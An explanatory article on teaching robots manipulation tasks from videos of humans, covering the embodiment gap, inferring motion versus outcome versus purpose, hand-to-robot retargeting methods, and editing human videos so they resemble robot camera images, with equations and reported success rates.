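# Specifying robot tasks with videos of humans, and the embodiment gap

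## What a human video tells a robot and what the embodiment gap is

Learning from human video is a branch of robotics in which a person shows a robot what to do by doing it on camera. The robot then has to reproduce the behaviour with a different body. The usual alternative is to steer a real robot through the task many times. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* that every hour of this takes hardware, an operator and a reset of the scene. Filming people is far cheaper, and people already do most of what anyone wants a robot to do.

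In a short video demonstration, a woman picks up a brush and sweeps a wooden block across the floor into a dustpan. The video records which objects she used, where the brush met the block, that she grasped the brush before she swept, the path of her hand, and the block in the dustpan at the end. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes video as an observation of how objects move, how contact unfolds and how a scene changes.

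The recording leaves out most of the information needed to drive a robot's motors. It contains no joint commands and doesn't record how hard she pressed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that images alone cannot fully determine the forces. She felt the bristles drag on the floor, but a camera can't record that sensation. The recording also doesn't include her reasons. Perhaps she was tidying up or wanted the block out of the way before someone stepped on it.

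The idea predates the neural networks now mostly used for it. Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba (1991), writing in Japanese, described "Teaching by Showing", in which stereo cameras filmed a person doing an assembly task by hand and software converted the actions into symbolic descriptions, then into commands for a robot arm. Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue (1994), in *Learning by watching*, developed this further using block assembly. Their system divided the continuous performance into separate operations in real time, identified the dependencies between them, and built a hierarchical plan. The robot did more than replay an arm movement, because it could use the plan to reach an equivalent goal in another workspace with a different starting layout. But the system was model-based and symbolic, an approach better suited to assembling blocks than to working in a kitchen. Interest revived once neural networks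 could learn from large collections of uncurated video. Eze and Crick (2024), in a review also called *Learning by Watching*, connect the revival to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled footage. After it had worked in computer vision, roboticists began to try it on videos from sites such as YouTube.

### The problem as a policy

A policy is the function, today usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into its next action. The action has to come from the robot's action space, meaning the set of commands it accepts. Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025), in *Phantom*, trained robots to do several household tasks from human videos, sweeping trash into a dustpan among them, and they write each action as

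$$a_t = (\mathbf{p}_t, \mathbf{R}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the position of the end effector (three coordinates), $\mathbf{R}_t$ is its orientation (six numbers), and $g_t$ is how far the gripper is open, from 0 to 1. The end effector is the part of the robot that touches objects, in this case a gripper with two flat jaws. Other robots take joint angles instead, and a robotic hand with fingers needs many more numbers than a gripper.

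When a person requests a task by video, the robot needs a policy of the form

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t, V)$$

This gives the probability of each action $a_t$, given the current observation $o_t$ and the video $V$. The observation is a camera image, often together with the robot's readings of its own joints (proprioception). After each action, the robot takes a new observation and uses it to choose the next action.

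The formula has no separate input for the goal, so "get the block into the dustpan" influences the robot only if the policy extracts it from $V$. Wang and colleagues write a more general version, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\leq t}, g, c_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $o_{\leq t}$ for everything observed so far. Here $g$ is an optional task specification, such as a written instruction or a picture of the desired end state, and is unrelated to the gripper's $g_t$. The last input, $c_t$, is optional context, which may include a demonstration. This version reduces to the simpler formula when $g$ is empty, $c_t$ is the video, and only the latest observation is kept.

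Training is where the missing commands begin to hurt. In ordinary imitation learning the robot's designers collect recordings in which every observation comes with the action that followed it, and they adjust $\theta$ to make those actions as probable as possible. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, give the standard objective, which in simplified form is

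$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, s_t, l)$$

with $s_t$ for the robot's own state and $l$ for a written instruction. A human video supplies frames that can stand in for $o_t$, though they show the wrong body. It supplies no $a_t$ and no $s_t$ at all. Either someone has to estimate the actions from the pictures, or the video has to contribute something other than actions.

A robot can use human videos at run time or during training. At run time, a person records one clip to request a task, and the robot processes the clip and does the task, ideally with no further training. During training, videos are used to update $\theta$, and afterwards the robot acts from $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ without a video as input. *Phantom* works this way. Lepert and colleagues filmed 250 to 350 demonstrations for each task in their main experiments, and a policy that has learned to sweep from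 such a set has no input for requesting a different task, such as stacking cups. Many systems that accept a clip at run time also learned from human videos beforehand.

How much the robot has to infer also depends on when it gets the video. If the block starts in a different place in each of 300 training videos, together they rule out many misreadings of the task, such as "move the brush along exactly this line", that a single clip at run time would leave open.

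Robots can take written instructions through vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a sentence and output actions. For sweeping, a sentence is probably good enough, and "clear the floor" states the purpose outright, which a video can't do. Video is more attractive when the task lies in the order of steps, the path or some fine movement. One of the tasks in *Phantom* is a simplified cleat hitch, a sailor's knot in which the rope follows a figure of eight. The knot is hard to describe in writing to someone who has never seen a cleat, because the description has to specify which side comes first, whether the rope goes over or under, and how far round it goes before crossing back. A few seconds of film shows all of this, while a photograph of the finished knot would show the final shape but leave out the sequence. Language is still useful alongside video,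 and a designer can supply both.

### Four parts of the embodiment gap

The embodiment gap is the set of differences between the human in the video and the robot that has to do the task. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whatever separates a reusable model or dataset from execution on a particular robot, so two robots with different arms also have a gap between them. Researchers also divide the human-to-robot gap in different ways. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (2026) lists appearance, kinematics and contact, while *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) treats camera differences as a related but separate problem. Together, these lists give four parts: appearance, kinematics, contact and force, and sensing and viewpoint.

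Appearance is the easiest part of the embodiment gap to see. The training video shows a sleeve and a hand, while the robot's own camera shows a metal arm. A policy trained only on images of hands can fail completely when it sees the arm instead. *Phantom* compares policies trained on unedited human frames with policies trained on frames in which the human arm was painted out and a robot drawn in. The policies trained on unedited frames succeeded in none of their 25 attempts at any task. With the edited frames, the robot swept at least one piece of trash into the dustpan in 80% of attempts. Both sets of policies used the same human demonstrations, so the editing accounts for the difference. Each policy was trained for a single task on a few hundred videos, and a model with much broader training might cope better with an unfamiliar arm.

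Kinematics concerns joints, their limits and how far the body can reach. The woman can tuck her elbow in and bend her wrist to bring the brush in low beside a table leg. A robot arm that puts its gripper in the same place may have to swing its elbow through the table leg to get there. Lepert and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the robot can follow the human's strategy, and that a robot may hit things the human hand avoided. They also asked their demonstrators to adapt to the robot's body by pinching objects between thumb and index finger, since a two-jaw gripper can do little else.

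Another way to narrow the embodiment gap is to change the robot. *Human-as-Humanoid* (2026) describes PrimeU, a humanoid whose upper body follows the proportions of an adult man in overall height, shoulder width and arm length, so that everyday demonstrations are roughly within the robot's reach. This shrinks the kinematic part of the gap, but human videos still don't contain robot commands, so the project has to convert each video into short sequences of PrimeU actions before a policy can learn from them.

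Contact and force are harder, because the video barely shows them. A soft, slightly sticky fingertip moulds itself to a brush handle, while a gripper pad may let the handle rotate. The brush slides over the block if pressed too lightly, and its bristles splay if pressed too hard. The path of the hand can look identical in all these cases. Domae and colleagues give the example of lifting a cup, where the goal stays the same but a different number of fingers changes both the grasp and the pattern of contact needed to succeed. They add that two robots can behave differently when given the same displacement command. A convincing picture of a robot doing the task therefore isn't enough. If the edited video shows a gripper floating a centimetre from the handle while the brush moves anyway, the policy learns from a physically impossible event. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent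 Interactions* argues that such mismatches make the video less valuable as training material.

The last part, sensing and viewpoint, covers where the sensors are and what they measure. In egocentric video, filmed from a head-worn camera, the picture swings whenever the person looks up. A robot's camera may be on a fixed stand, at a different height and with a narrower field of view, so a dustpan at the bottom of the person's video may be outside the robot's image. Lepert and colleagues filmed from a third-person position and assumed that the training videos and the robot's camera had similar viewpoints. A person also guides the brush partly by touch. When the block snags on the edge of the dustpan, she feels it and lifts the brush slightly, but the video doesn't show why. A robot without touch sensors can learn that people sometimes lift the brush there, but not what they were responding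 to.

### Motion, outcome and purpose

Even if the robot had a perfect copy of the woman's body, and so no embodiment gap, it would still have to decide what to reproduce: the motion, the outcome or the purpose. The motion is how her body moved. Her hand travelled forty centimetres to the right, close to the floor, with a flick at the end. The outcome is how the objects ended up, in this case with the block in the dustpan. The purpose is what that outcome was for, such as a clear floor.

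The distinction comes from research on how children and apes learn from others. In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, Carpenter and Call separate the actions, results and goals that an observer can copy. Copying only the action is mimicry, copying only the result is emulation, and pursuing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, regardless of what she did or achieved, is goal emulation. They later added context as another source of information, because circumstances interfere with all three. If the lid of a box gets stuck, an observer can have the same goal as the demonstrator and repeat her movements exactly, but still fail to open the box.

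A robot that watches a woman sweep a block into a dustpan could copy her motion, the outcome or her purpose, and small changes to the scene show the difference. If the block is moved twenty centimetres to the left, a robot that reproduces the motion sweeps bare floor, while one that reproduces the outcome goes to the block. If there are also crumbs next to the block, the robot pursuing the outcome sweeps up the block and stops, while one pursuing a clear floor sweeps up the crumbs too. If the brush is replaced with a cloth, only the purpose still determines what the robot should do. One four-level benchmark tests robots on changes of this kind. Had the woman been rescuing a toy for a child, the dustpan would have been only a convenient tray, and sweeping up the crumbs would be a mistake.

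In the original scene, with the original objects, all these robots could behave identically. One video is compatible with several tasks, and a little probability shows how serious this is. For two candidate tasks $G_1$ and $G_2$,

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid V)}{P(G_2 \mid V)} = \frac{P(V \mid G_1)}{P(V \mid G_2)} \cdot \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}$$

If a person clearing the floor and a person fetching the block are equally likely to produce this video, the first fraction on the right equals one. The video then leaves the odds unchanged, and the robot's choice depends on what it assumed beforehand. Watching the video more closely doesn't help. Ogawara, Takamatsu and colleagues describe the same problem in *Extraction of essential interactions through multiple observations of human demonstrations*. Without prior knowledge of the task, nobody can tell from a single demonstration which interactions are essential,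 so they observe several.

Sometimes the person's choice of method does carry information. *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, by Lopes, Melo and colleagues, gives an example in which either of two actions, A or B, leads from state X to state Y. The demonstrator does A. An observer who cares only about the result has no preference between A and B. An observer who infers intentions concludes that the goal was probably "reach Y using A", because a demonstrator who merely wanted Y could have used B. A demonstrator with the goal "reach Y using A" would do A every time, twice as often as one who merely wanted Y and picked an action at random. Where several goals remain equally likely, the model ranks them at random.

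That inference goes wrong when the demonstrator's body explains her choice. She may have flicked her wrist only because the movement is easy for a person. The model of Lopes and colleagues can allow for constraints on the demonstrator, much as infants seem to, but only if it has a description of what else she could have done. A robot therefore needs some information about human arms as well as its own. Otherwise it may treat the flick as part of the task and struggle to reproduce a movement the task doesn't require.

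Once a robot has determined what to copy, it still needs a way to measure whether it has succeeded. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as the correspondence problem, which is how to map actions, states and effects from one agent to another when their bodies differ. Their system, JABBERWOCKY, takes captured data from a human demonstrator and generates robot commands according to different metrics. The choice of metric can change which attempt counts as good. If the metric is the distance between the sweeping robot's gripper path and the woman's hand path, an attempt that follows her hand perfectly but misses the block scores better than a clumsy one that gets the block into the dustpan. The clumsy attempt scores better if the metric is the block's final position.

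## Converting hand motion into robot motion

The most direct way to use a human video is to measure how the hand moved and compute robot commands that produce a corresponding movement. Roboticists call this retargeting. The commands supply the actions $a_t$ that the video lacks. A policy can then train on the video and commands much as it would on a recording of a steered robot, or the robot can play the commands back.

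The conversion has five steps. Software estimates the 3D pose of the hand in each frame, moves that pose from the camera's coordinates into the robot's, maps it to a pose for the end effector, solves for joint angles that produce that pose, and sends those angles to the motors. An early error carries through to the end, because the later steps process a bad hand estimate the same way as a strange but real movement.

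### Finding the hand

Most current systems describe the hand with MANO, a computer model of the human hand controlled by a short list of numbers. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DexMV*, write the 3D positions of its joints as

$$j_t = J(\theta_t, \beta_t, r_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ contains the rotations of 15 joints in frame $t$, $\beta_t$ describes the proportions of the person's hand, and $r_t$ gives the position and orientation of the whole hand. A neural network predicts these numbers from the frame. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimator named HaMeR, which turns one ordinary colour image into 21 keypoints on the hand and 778 points on its surface. WiLoR is another such estimator.

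The model always produces a complete hand, even when the camera can't see all the fingers. When the woman in the sweeping video grips her brush, the handle and her own knuckles hide several fingertips. The network fills those in from what hands usually do, and the result looks as complete as any other frame. The hidden fingertips are often the ones touching the object. Qin and colleagues filmed from the front and the side to reduce the problem. *DUO Policy* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses three cameras, discards low-confidence WiLoR detections, and smooths the remaining path. Smoothing removes jitter, but it can't recover the position of a finger that stayed hidden throughout the grasp.

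The hand's distance from the camera is also hard to estimate, because a large hand far away and a small hand close up can look the same in the image. If the demonstrator's hand is 10% larger than the estimator assumes, the estimate will be about 9% too close to the camera, which is more than 5 cm at a distance of 60 cm. The estimated hand would still line up perfectly when drawn over the video. A depth camera removes much of this error, and both DexMV and DUO Policy use one. Video from the internet has no depth measurements, so software has to estimate depth as well.

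The next step changes coordinates:

$${}^{W}T_{H} = {}^{W}T_{C}\,{}^{C}T_{H}$$

Each $T$ is a matrix holding a position and an orientation. ${}^{C}T_{H}$ is the hand's pose relative to the camera, ${}^{W}T_{C}$ is the camera's pose in the robot's workspace, and their product is the hand's pose in that workspace. A researcher can measure ${}^{W}T_{C}$ once if the camera is fixed, but it changes in every frame if the camera is head-worn, and any error in the estimated head movement then looks like hand movement.

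### From thumb and index finger to a gripper

A two-finger gripper needs a position, an orientation and an opening. Zhang and colleagues set the position at the midpoint between a joint of the thumb and the knuckle at the base of the index finger, because this point stays fairly steady while the hand closes. The wrist is too far from the object, and the midpoint between the fingertips shifts whenever the fingers move. They find the orientation by fitting a plane through five keypoints, four on the index finger and one on the thumb. One axis is perpendicular to the plane, another runs along the first segment of the index finger, and these two determine the third.

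The opening comes from the distance $d_t$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

$$g_t = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{d_t - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}\right)\right)$$

The constants $d_{\text{closed}}$ and $d_{\text{open}}$ are the fingertip distances that count as fully closed and fully open, and the minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1. If $d_{\text{closed}}$ is 20 mm and $d_{\text{open}}$ is 100 mm, fingertips 60 mm apart give a half-open gripper.

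Jia and colleagues use a simpler mapping. They compute one offset between hand and gripper from the first frame and apply it to every later frame. They treat the gripper as open or closed depending on whether the fingertip distance passes a threshold, and use the next few gripper poses as action labels for training.

Some tasks need even less information about the hand. In *Zero-Shot Robot Manipulation from Passive Human Videos*, Bharadhwaj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) ignored the fingers and trained a model on kitchen videos to predict where the palm would go over the next two seconds. A robot arm following those predictions moved objects such as drawers and bowls in a plausible way in about 40–60% of attempts. When the model was given a picture of a particular goal, the robot reached that goal in about 30–40% of attempts. The tasks were coarse, and the model was trained without robot demonstrations.

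The mapping fails when a person uses their fingers to move an object within the hand. For example, a person can roll a screwdriver between their fingertips while their palm barely moves. After retargeting, the gripper stays still or perhaps opens and closes slightly, and the screwdriver doesn't turn. A more accurate hand estimate wouldn't help, because two flat jaws cannot roll an object the way fingers can. The robot needs another strategy, such as rotating its wrist, which the video doesn't show.

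### Joint angles and unreachable poses

Forward kinematics computes the end effector's pose from a given set of joint angles. Inverse kinematics searches for joint angles that produce a desired pose. Several solutions may exist, and if the solver switches between them from one frame to the next, the elbow can jump. A pose has no solution if it is out of reach or would require bending a joint past its limit.

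Extra hardware can help a robot match more hand poses. Zhang and colleagues added a sixth joint to an inexpensive five-joint arm because it couldn't reach every orientation. Jia and colleagues use an interface that estimates the demonstrator's hand pose during filming, solves the robot's inverse kinematics, and alerts her when the robot couldn't follow, so she can change the movement. This doesn't work for existing videos, where the only options are to use a nearby pose or discard the clip.

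An arm carrying a robotic hand has many more joints to solve for. *Dex-X* (2026) solves for them in two passes. It first fits the arm to the wrist's path with the fingers held in a standard position, then adjusts the arm and all 22 hand joints together.

### Matching a robotic hand

For the fingers, most methods minimise the difference between corresponding vectors on the two hands. *AnyTeleop* (2023), a system for steering robotic hands by camera, uses an objective of this form:

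$$\min_{q_t} \sum_i \lVert \alpha v_t^i - f_i(q_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert q_t - q_{t-1} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_l \le q_t \le q_u$$

The unknown $q_t$ is the list of robot joint angles at time $t$. Each $v_t^i$ is a vector between two points on the human hand, such as from the palm to the tip of the index finger. The function $f_i(q_t)$ gives the matching vector on the robot hand, computed by forward kinematics. The factor $\alpha$ corrects for the difference in size between the two hands. The second term penalises a change from the previous solution $q_{t-1}$, and a larger weight $\lambda$ makes the motion smoother but the match less exact. The vectors $q_l$ and $q_u$ are the lower and upper joint limits.

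Qin and colleagues found that with fingertip vectors alone, the tips ended up in the right places but the fingers bent the wrong way and passed through the object. Adding vectors from the palm to the middle segment of each finger supplied the missing information about how the fingers bend.

The size factor causes a subtler problem because it also scales the gap between the fingertips. Suppose a person pinches a 40 mm block between thumb and index finger, and the robot hand is 1.5 times as large as hers. Setting $\alpha = 1.5$ turns the 40 mm between her fingertips into a 60 mm target. If the block sits in the middle, each robot fingertip stops 10 mm short of it, even though the pose may satisfy the objective perfectly. Leaving the thumb-to-index vector out of the sum doesn't help, because that vector is the difference between the two palm-to-fingertip vectors, and scaling both of those by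 1.5 scales it too.

One remedy is to use different factors for different vectors. *Robotic Telekinesis* (2022) reports that factors below 1 worked best for steering a robotic hand, with 0.8 for vectors between a finger and the thumb and 0.5 for vectors between a finger and the palm. In the example, 0.8 gives a target of 32 mm. The block stops the fingertips before they get that close, so the motors keep pressing them against it. But these factors need tuning. *Geometric Retargeting* (2025) points out that they vary between people and that no linear scaling maps the region a human's fingertips can reach onto the region a robot's can.

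A contact-preserving term changes the target itself when the person seems to be pinching. *DexPilot* (2019) introduced a widely reused version. In simplified form, if $d_i$ is the distance between a human finger and the thumb, the robot's target distance is

$$d_i^{*} = \begin{cases} \alpha d_i & \text{if } d_i > \varepsilon \\ \eta_1 & \text{if } d_i \le \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold for what counts as a pinch and $\eta_1$ is 0.1 mm. The robot's finger and thumb therefore try to close completely, and whatever lies between them stops them. Another term keeps two fingers at least 30 mm apart when both are pinching against the thumb, so that they don't collide. The method has lasted well. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a user study of teleoperation, still uses the DexPilot objective, with a size factor of 1.15.

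If $\varepsilon$ is below 40 mm, though, pinching the block doesn't trigger the rule, and the 60 mm target remains unchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger, the robot may clench when the person is only bringing her fingers together. The rule depends only on the fingers, not on the block. This is tolerable during teleoperation because the operator sees the gap and closes her hand further, but a person in a finished video can't make that correction.

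More recent methods therefore include the object. Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, connect 21 points on the hand and 50 on the object into a mesh, then build a second mesh with the robot's hand and the same object points. For each point $\mathbf{u}_i$, which has $n_i$ neighbours in the mesh, they compute

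$$L_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i} (\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{u}_j)$$

which is the point's position relative to the average of its neighbours. The solver looks for joint angles that change these relative positions as little as possible, while also keeping the hand out of the object. For a fingertip whose neighbours all lie on the block, stopping 10 mm short changes $L_i$ by 10 mm. The gap now counts as an error, whatever the size of the hand.

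It is also possible to keep the contacts and discard the finger motion. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FSAG*, train a network to predict where each finger should touch an object. From each human clip they take a frame showing the object alone and the first frame with a stable grasp, and mark the position of each fingertip as a soft spot on its own map. The network learns to produce these five maps from the picture of the object, using visual features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A depth camera then helps place the predicted regions on the object's surface, and an optimiser searches for a grasp. Besides terms for holding the object firmly and avoiding collisions, its objective contains

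$$E_{\text{aff}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C}\ \min_{x \in S_{g(j)}} \lVert c_j - x \rVert^2$$

where $C$ is the set of contact points on the robot hand, $c_j$ is one of them, and $S_{g(j)}$ is the region predicted for that finger. For the block, the regions would lie on opposite faces, 40 mm apart for any hand.

The training set has only 130 grasps of 13 everyday objects. Han and colleagues measured a divergence of 2.49 between the predicted maps and the human contacts, compared with 11.18 for an earlier keypoint method trained on the same data (lower is better). This measures agreement about where fingers go, which doesn't guarantee that the robot can lift the object. The researchers also moved the method between robotic hands without retraining, by swapping the kinematic model. However, the method predicts only the grasp. It could determine where a robot holds the brush, but the sweeping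 motion would have to come from another source.

### Tracking the path under real physics

Even a path with good contacts specifies only where the fingers should be, not the object's weight, the friction or how hard to squeeze. *Gen2Dex* (2026) notes that robots often can't execute such paths directly. Many methods therefore use the retargeted path as a reference. A simulator models gravity and contact, and an algorithm searches for commands that move the object while staying close to the reference.

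In DexMV, an early example, Qin and colleagues filmed people moving household objects to a target, pouring from a mug, and placing things in a container, at around 100 demonstrations an hour. They retargeted the videos to a simulated robotic hand with 30 degrees of freedom. To convert joint angles into motor commands, they fitted a smooth curve through the angles and computed the torques that would produce that motion. The torques don't account for the hand's grip on the object.

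They then used the converted demonstrations to guide reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that scored well. With the demonstrations, the policies solved tasks that reinforcement learning alone could not. Because the policy also learned from its own attempts, the demonstrations didn't have to be perfect. The experiments were all done in simulation.

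Feng and colleagues' system, REGRIND, carries the approach onto real hands. Its command at each moment is

$$q_t^{\text{target}} = \bar{q}_t + a \odot \pi_\theta(\bar{q}_t, o_t)$$

where $\bar{q}_t$ is the pose from the retargeted path and the policy $\pi_\theta$ contributes only a correction, with $a$ setting how large the correction to each joint can be. The reward depends mainly on how closely the object follows its demonstrated path, which makes the outcome count for more than the motion. Training episodes begin at many different points along the path, so the policy can practise turning the screwdriver before it has learned to pick it up.

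One experiment tested whether the contacts in the reference matter by comparing that reference with one from ordinary inverse kinematics, using the same reinforcement learning for both. The tasks were operating scissors and turning a screwdriver, each tested on two models of robotic hand, LEAP and WUJI.

| Hand and tool | Ordinary reference, simulation | Contact-preserving reference, simulation | Contact-preserving reference, real robot |
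|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, scissors | 2.0% | 99.8% | 9/10 |
| LEAP, screwdriver | 0.0% | 99.7% | 10/10 |
| WUJI, scissors | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0/10 |
| WUJI, screwdriver | 3.1% | 98.8% | 9/10 |

The very large difference in simulation suggests that reinforcement learning can't easily repair a reference that starts with fingers inside the object. But the failure with the WUJI hand and scissors shows that results in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. Feng and colleagues attribute that failure to the hand's motors and an inaccurate 3D model of the scissors. A competing method, DexMachina, also scored above 99% with the screwdrivers in simulation but managed only 2 out of 10 and 5 out of 10 in reality. REGRIND also had better inputs than an ordinary video provides, since it started from 3D recordings of hand and object, and a motion-capture system gave the robot the object's position throughout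 each trial.

*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary colour video, including internet clips. It tracks the hand with the HaWoR estimator, generates a 3D model of the object from a single frame, and follows the object's pose through the clip. It then brings hand and object to a common scale and retargets the hand motion to the robot by matching fingertip positions. Finally, an algorithm searches for robot commands in simulation, without reinforcement learning. Every half second of simulated time, it tries 1,024 variations of the next three seconds of commands, shifts its plan towards those that follow the video best, and repeats this for up to 32 rounds. This produces a single sequence of commands for each clip, whereas REGRIND produces a policy that can react.

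Much of the design deals with noise in references made from video. The first frame may show the hand a few centimetres from an object it should be holding, so in simulation the object would fall at once. Paliwal and colleagues therefore hold the object in place for a short warm-up while the robot hand finds a grip. They apply random pushes during this search to rule out precarious grasps, and add a penalty when the object fails to leave or return to its resting surface at the right time.

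The earlier method they built on succeeded on 25% of 655 reconstructed clips. Adding the warm-up raised this to 66%, and all three changes together raised it to 71%. On 1,352 clean motion-capture recordings the gain was smaller, from 72% to 81%, as one would expect if the changes mostly compensate for noise. Success means that the object averaged less than 10 cm and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) from its reference. This is a loose standard for tasks like inserting a plug, since a 40 mm block could be 80 mm off its path and still pass.

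The pipeline produced 500 trajectories that people checked by eye. Paliwal and colleagues played back ten of them on real robot arms and hands, including whisking, pouring and hammering. They set the starting pose manually and ran the motions at roughly half speed. These runs show that an internet clip can be turned into robot motion, but they don't measure how reliably. Usable footage is also scarce. Of 2,000 ten-second clips from a dataset already filtered for hands touching objects, only 187 showed meaningful manipulation, and 83 passed all the quality checks for reconstruction.

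Simulation finds a force that works for an object with an assumed weight and friction, but it doesn't recover the forces missing from the video. Almost any firm grip works for a wooden block, but a grip that suits a full carton may crush an empty one. *Do as I Do* assumes rigid objects, so it can't model crushing. It also can't reliably distinguish a finger touching an object from one passing in front of it. Recordings that would settle such questions are rare, and Ye and colleagues list touch and contact force among the signals that robot datasets most lack.

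### Using human motion only where it is accurate enough

Errors of a centimetre or two remain even in careful work, but they matter more at some points in a task than at others. Pushing a coffee pod into its holder, for example, takes much more precision than carrying it across a table. Jia and colleagues base DUO Policy on this difference. They write $\varepsilon(s)$ for the largest error in gripper pose from which the task can still succeed in state $s$, and $\eta(s)$ for the systematic error in the retargeted human data. Where $\varepsilon(s) < |\eta(s)|$, the human data leads the robot to fail. In a simulated coffee task, they briefly shifted an expert's movements by 2 cm and then let the expert continue. The shift lowered the success rate by 9.4 percentage points in states that needed precision and by 0.2 points elsewhere.

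DUO Policy has two policies. The hand policy learns from retargeted human videos and uses a view of the whole scene to move the gripper to roughly the right place. A person watches the robot run this policy and takes over whenever it is about to fail. These corrections train the robot policy, which takes only the view from a wrist camera as input and outputs movements relative to the gripper. A correction learned with a coffee machine in one place therefore works when the machine is in another. The takeovers also train a gate, a small network that uses the wrist view to select which policy controls the robot.

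In a simulated coffee test, the hand policy alone never completed the task. The robot policy alone succeeded in 33% of trials with the machine in places its training data hadn't covered, and the combination in 79%. On real robots, Jia and colleagues gave every method the same data-collection time:

| Task | DUO Policy | Robot data only | Human and robot data in one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk cleanup | 17/20 | 9/20 | 0/20 |
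| Candy sorting (per bag) | 72/80 | 28/80 | 47/80 |
| Making pod coffee | 14/20 | 2/20 | 2/20 |

The average gain is 51.7 points over robot data alone and 43.8 points over whichever alternative did better on each task. For candy sorting, ten minutes of human demonstrations and thirty minutes of corrections gave 90% success, while the policy trained only on robot data needed 110 minutes to reach 82.5%. Mixing both kinds of data in a single policy helped with candy sorting but ruined desk cleanup, where human errors carried over into the precise steps. Other ways of mixing the data may work better.

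The advantage in simulation was smaller, averaging 12.9 points over the best alternative, and those experiments used no human videos. Jia and colleagues instead imitated the embodiment gap with demonstrations from another robot, shifted by up to 2 cm. On a simple stacking task with generous tolerances, policies without the division did as well or better. The method also needs a robot and a skilled operator, an expense that human video was supposed to reduce. Replacing the hand policy may mean collecting the operator's corrections again, because they respond to that policy's mistakes.

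## Making human and robot images look alike

Retargeting assigns a robot action to each frame of a human video, but it doesn't change the images. A policy trained on images of hands can still fail when the robot's camera shows a gripper, even if every action in its training data was correct.

Correct actions don't prevent this, because training only shapes the network's output for images like the ones in the training set. When the woman sweeps, the right action depends on where her hand is relative to the brush. A network can work that out from the skin-coloured pixels beside the handle, and nothing in training discourages it from relying on them. If a metal arm appears there instead, the network still outputs an action, but no training example determined what that action should be. Errors also build up, because a bad first action moves the gripper somewhere the videos never showed, making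 the next image even less like the training images.

The usual remedy is to convert both sets of images into a common form. If $o^{\text{human}}$ is a frame of the video and $o^{\text{robot}}$ a frame from the robot's camera, the designer looks for two conversions such that

$$\phi_h(o^{\text{human}}) \approx \phi_r(o^{\text{robot}})$$

whenever the hand and the gripper are in corresponding poses. The policy trains on the output of $\phi_h$ and later runs on the output of $\phi_r$. That output can be an edited picture, a generated video or a list of 3D positions.

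### Painting the robot into the video

In Phantom, Lepert and colleagues replace the person's arm in each image with a rendered robot. Software marks the arm's pixels, and an inpainting program replaces them with plausible background. A renderer then draws a 3D model of the robot with its gripper at the retargeted pose. Because a depth camera recorded the scene, the renderer can leave out any part of the robot that a nearer object would hide. At run time, the software also draws the rendered robot over the real one in the robot's camera images, so that colours and textures match those in training.

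The robot had never succeeded with unedited frames. With the edited frames, it put a book into a container in 92% of its 25 attempts. It stacked two cups that differed in diameter by only 1.5 cm in 72%, turned a box onto a new face in 72%, and tied the cleat hitch in 64%. Sweeping was less thorough than readers might assume from the 80% mentioned earlier. The robot swept up at least five of the six pieces of trash in only 40% of attempts.

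Lepert and colleagues also tried simpler edits. One blacks out the human or robot arm and draws a red line along its length. This makes the human and robot images look fairly similar, but the policies failed every attempt at every task. The red line comes from EgoMimic, a project that also trained on robot recordings and used a robot whose arms were closely aligned with the person's. The edit may work better under those conditions.

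Drawing the robot into the image seems to matter much more than filling in the background cleanly. For a version of the sweeping task with a single piece of trash, the researchers filmed 950 demonstrations in many indoor and outdoor places, then tested the robot in places the videos didn't include. It succeeded in 72% of attempts on a lawn and 84% in a lounge, but only 64% in the lounge on an unfamiliar surface. When they repeated the lounge test with a crude inpainting program that left visible smears, success fell to 76%, a difference of two attempts out of 25. When they blacked out the human arm instead and still drew in the robot, it fell to 60%.

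All these videos were filmed for robots, with a depth camera and people who pinched objects the way a gripper would. In *Masquerade*, Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025) applied the same editing to EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of head-worn camera videos that were not filmed for robots and show people doing their normal kitchen activities. EPIC-Kitchens has no depth recordings, so the estimated distance to the hand is too unreliable for the hand's motion to serve as robot actions.

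Masquerade therefore uses the edited clips for something less demanding. An image network learns to predict where the drawn grippers will appear in the picture over the next several frames, which requires only 2D positions. The actions come from 50 recordings of a real robot for each task, all made in a single scene. While the policy learns from those recordings, the network continues to train on the edited clips. The combined training objective is

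$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}}$ is the error in the predicted gripper positions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}$ is the error in the robot's actions, and $\lambda$ is 10.

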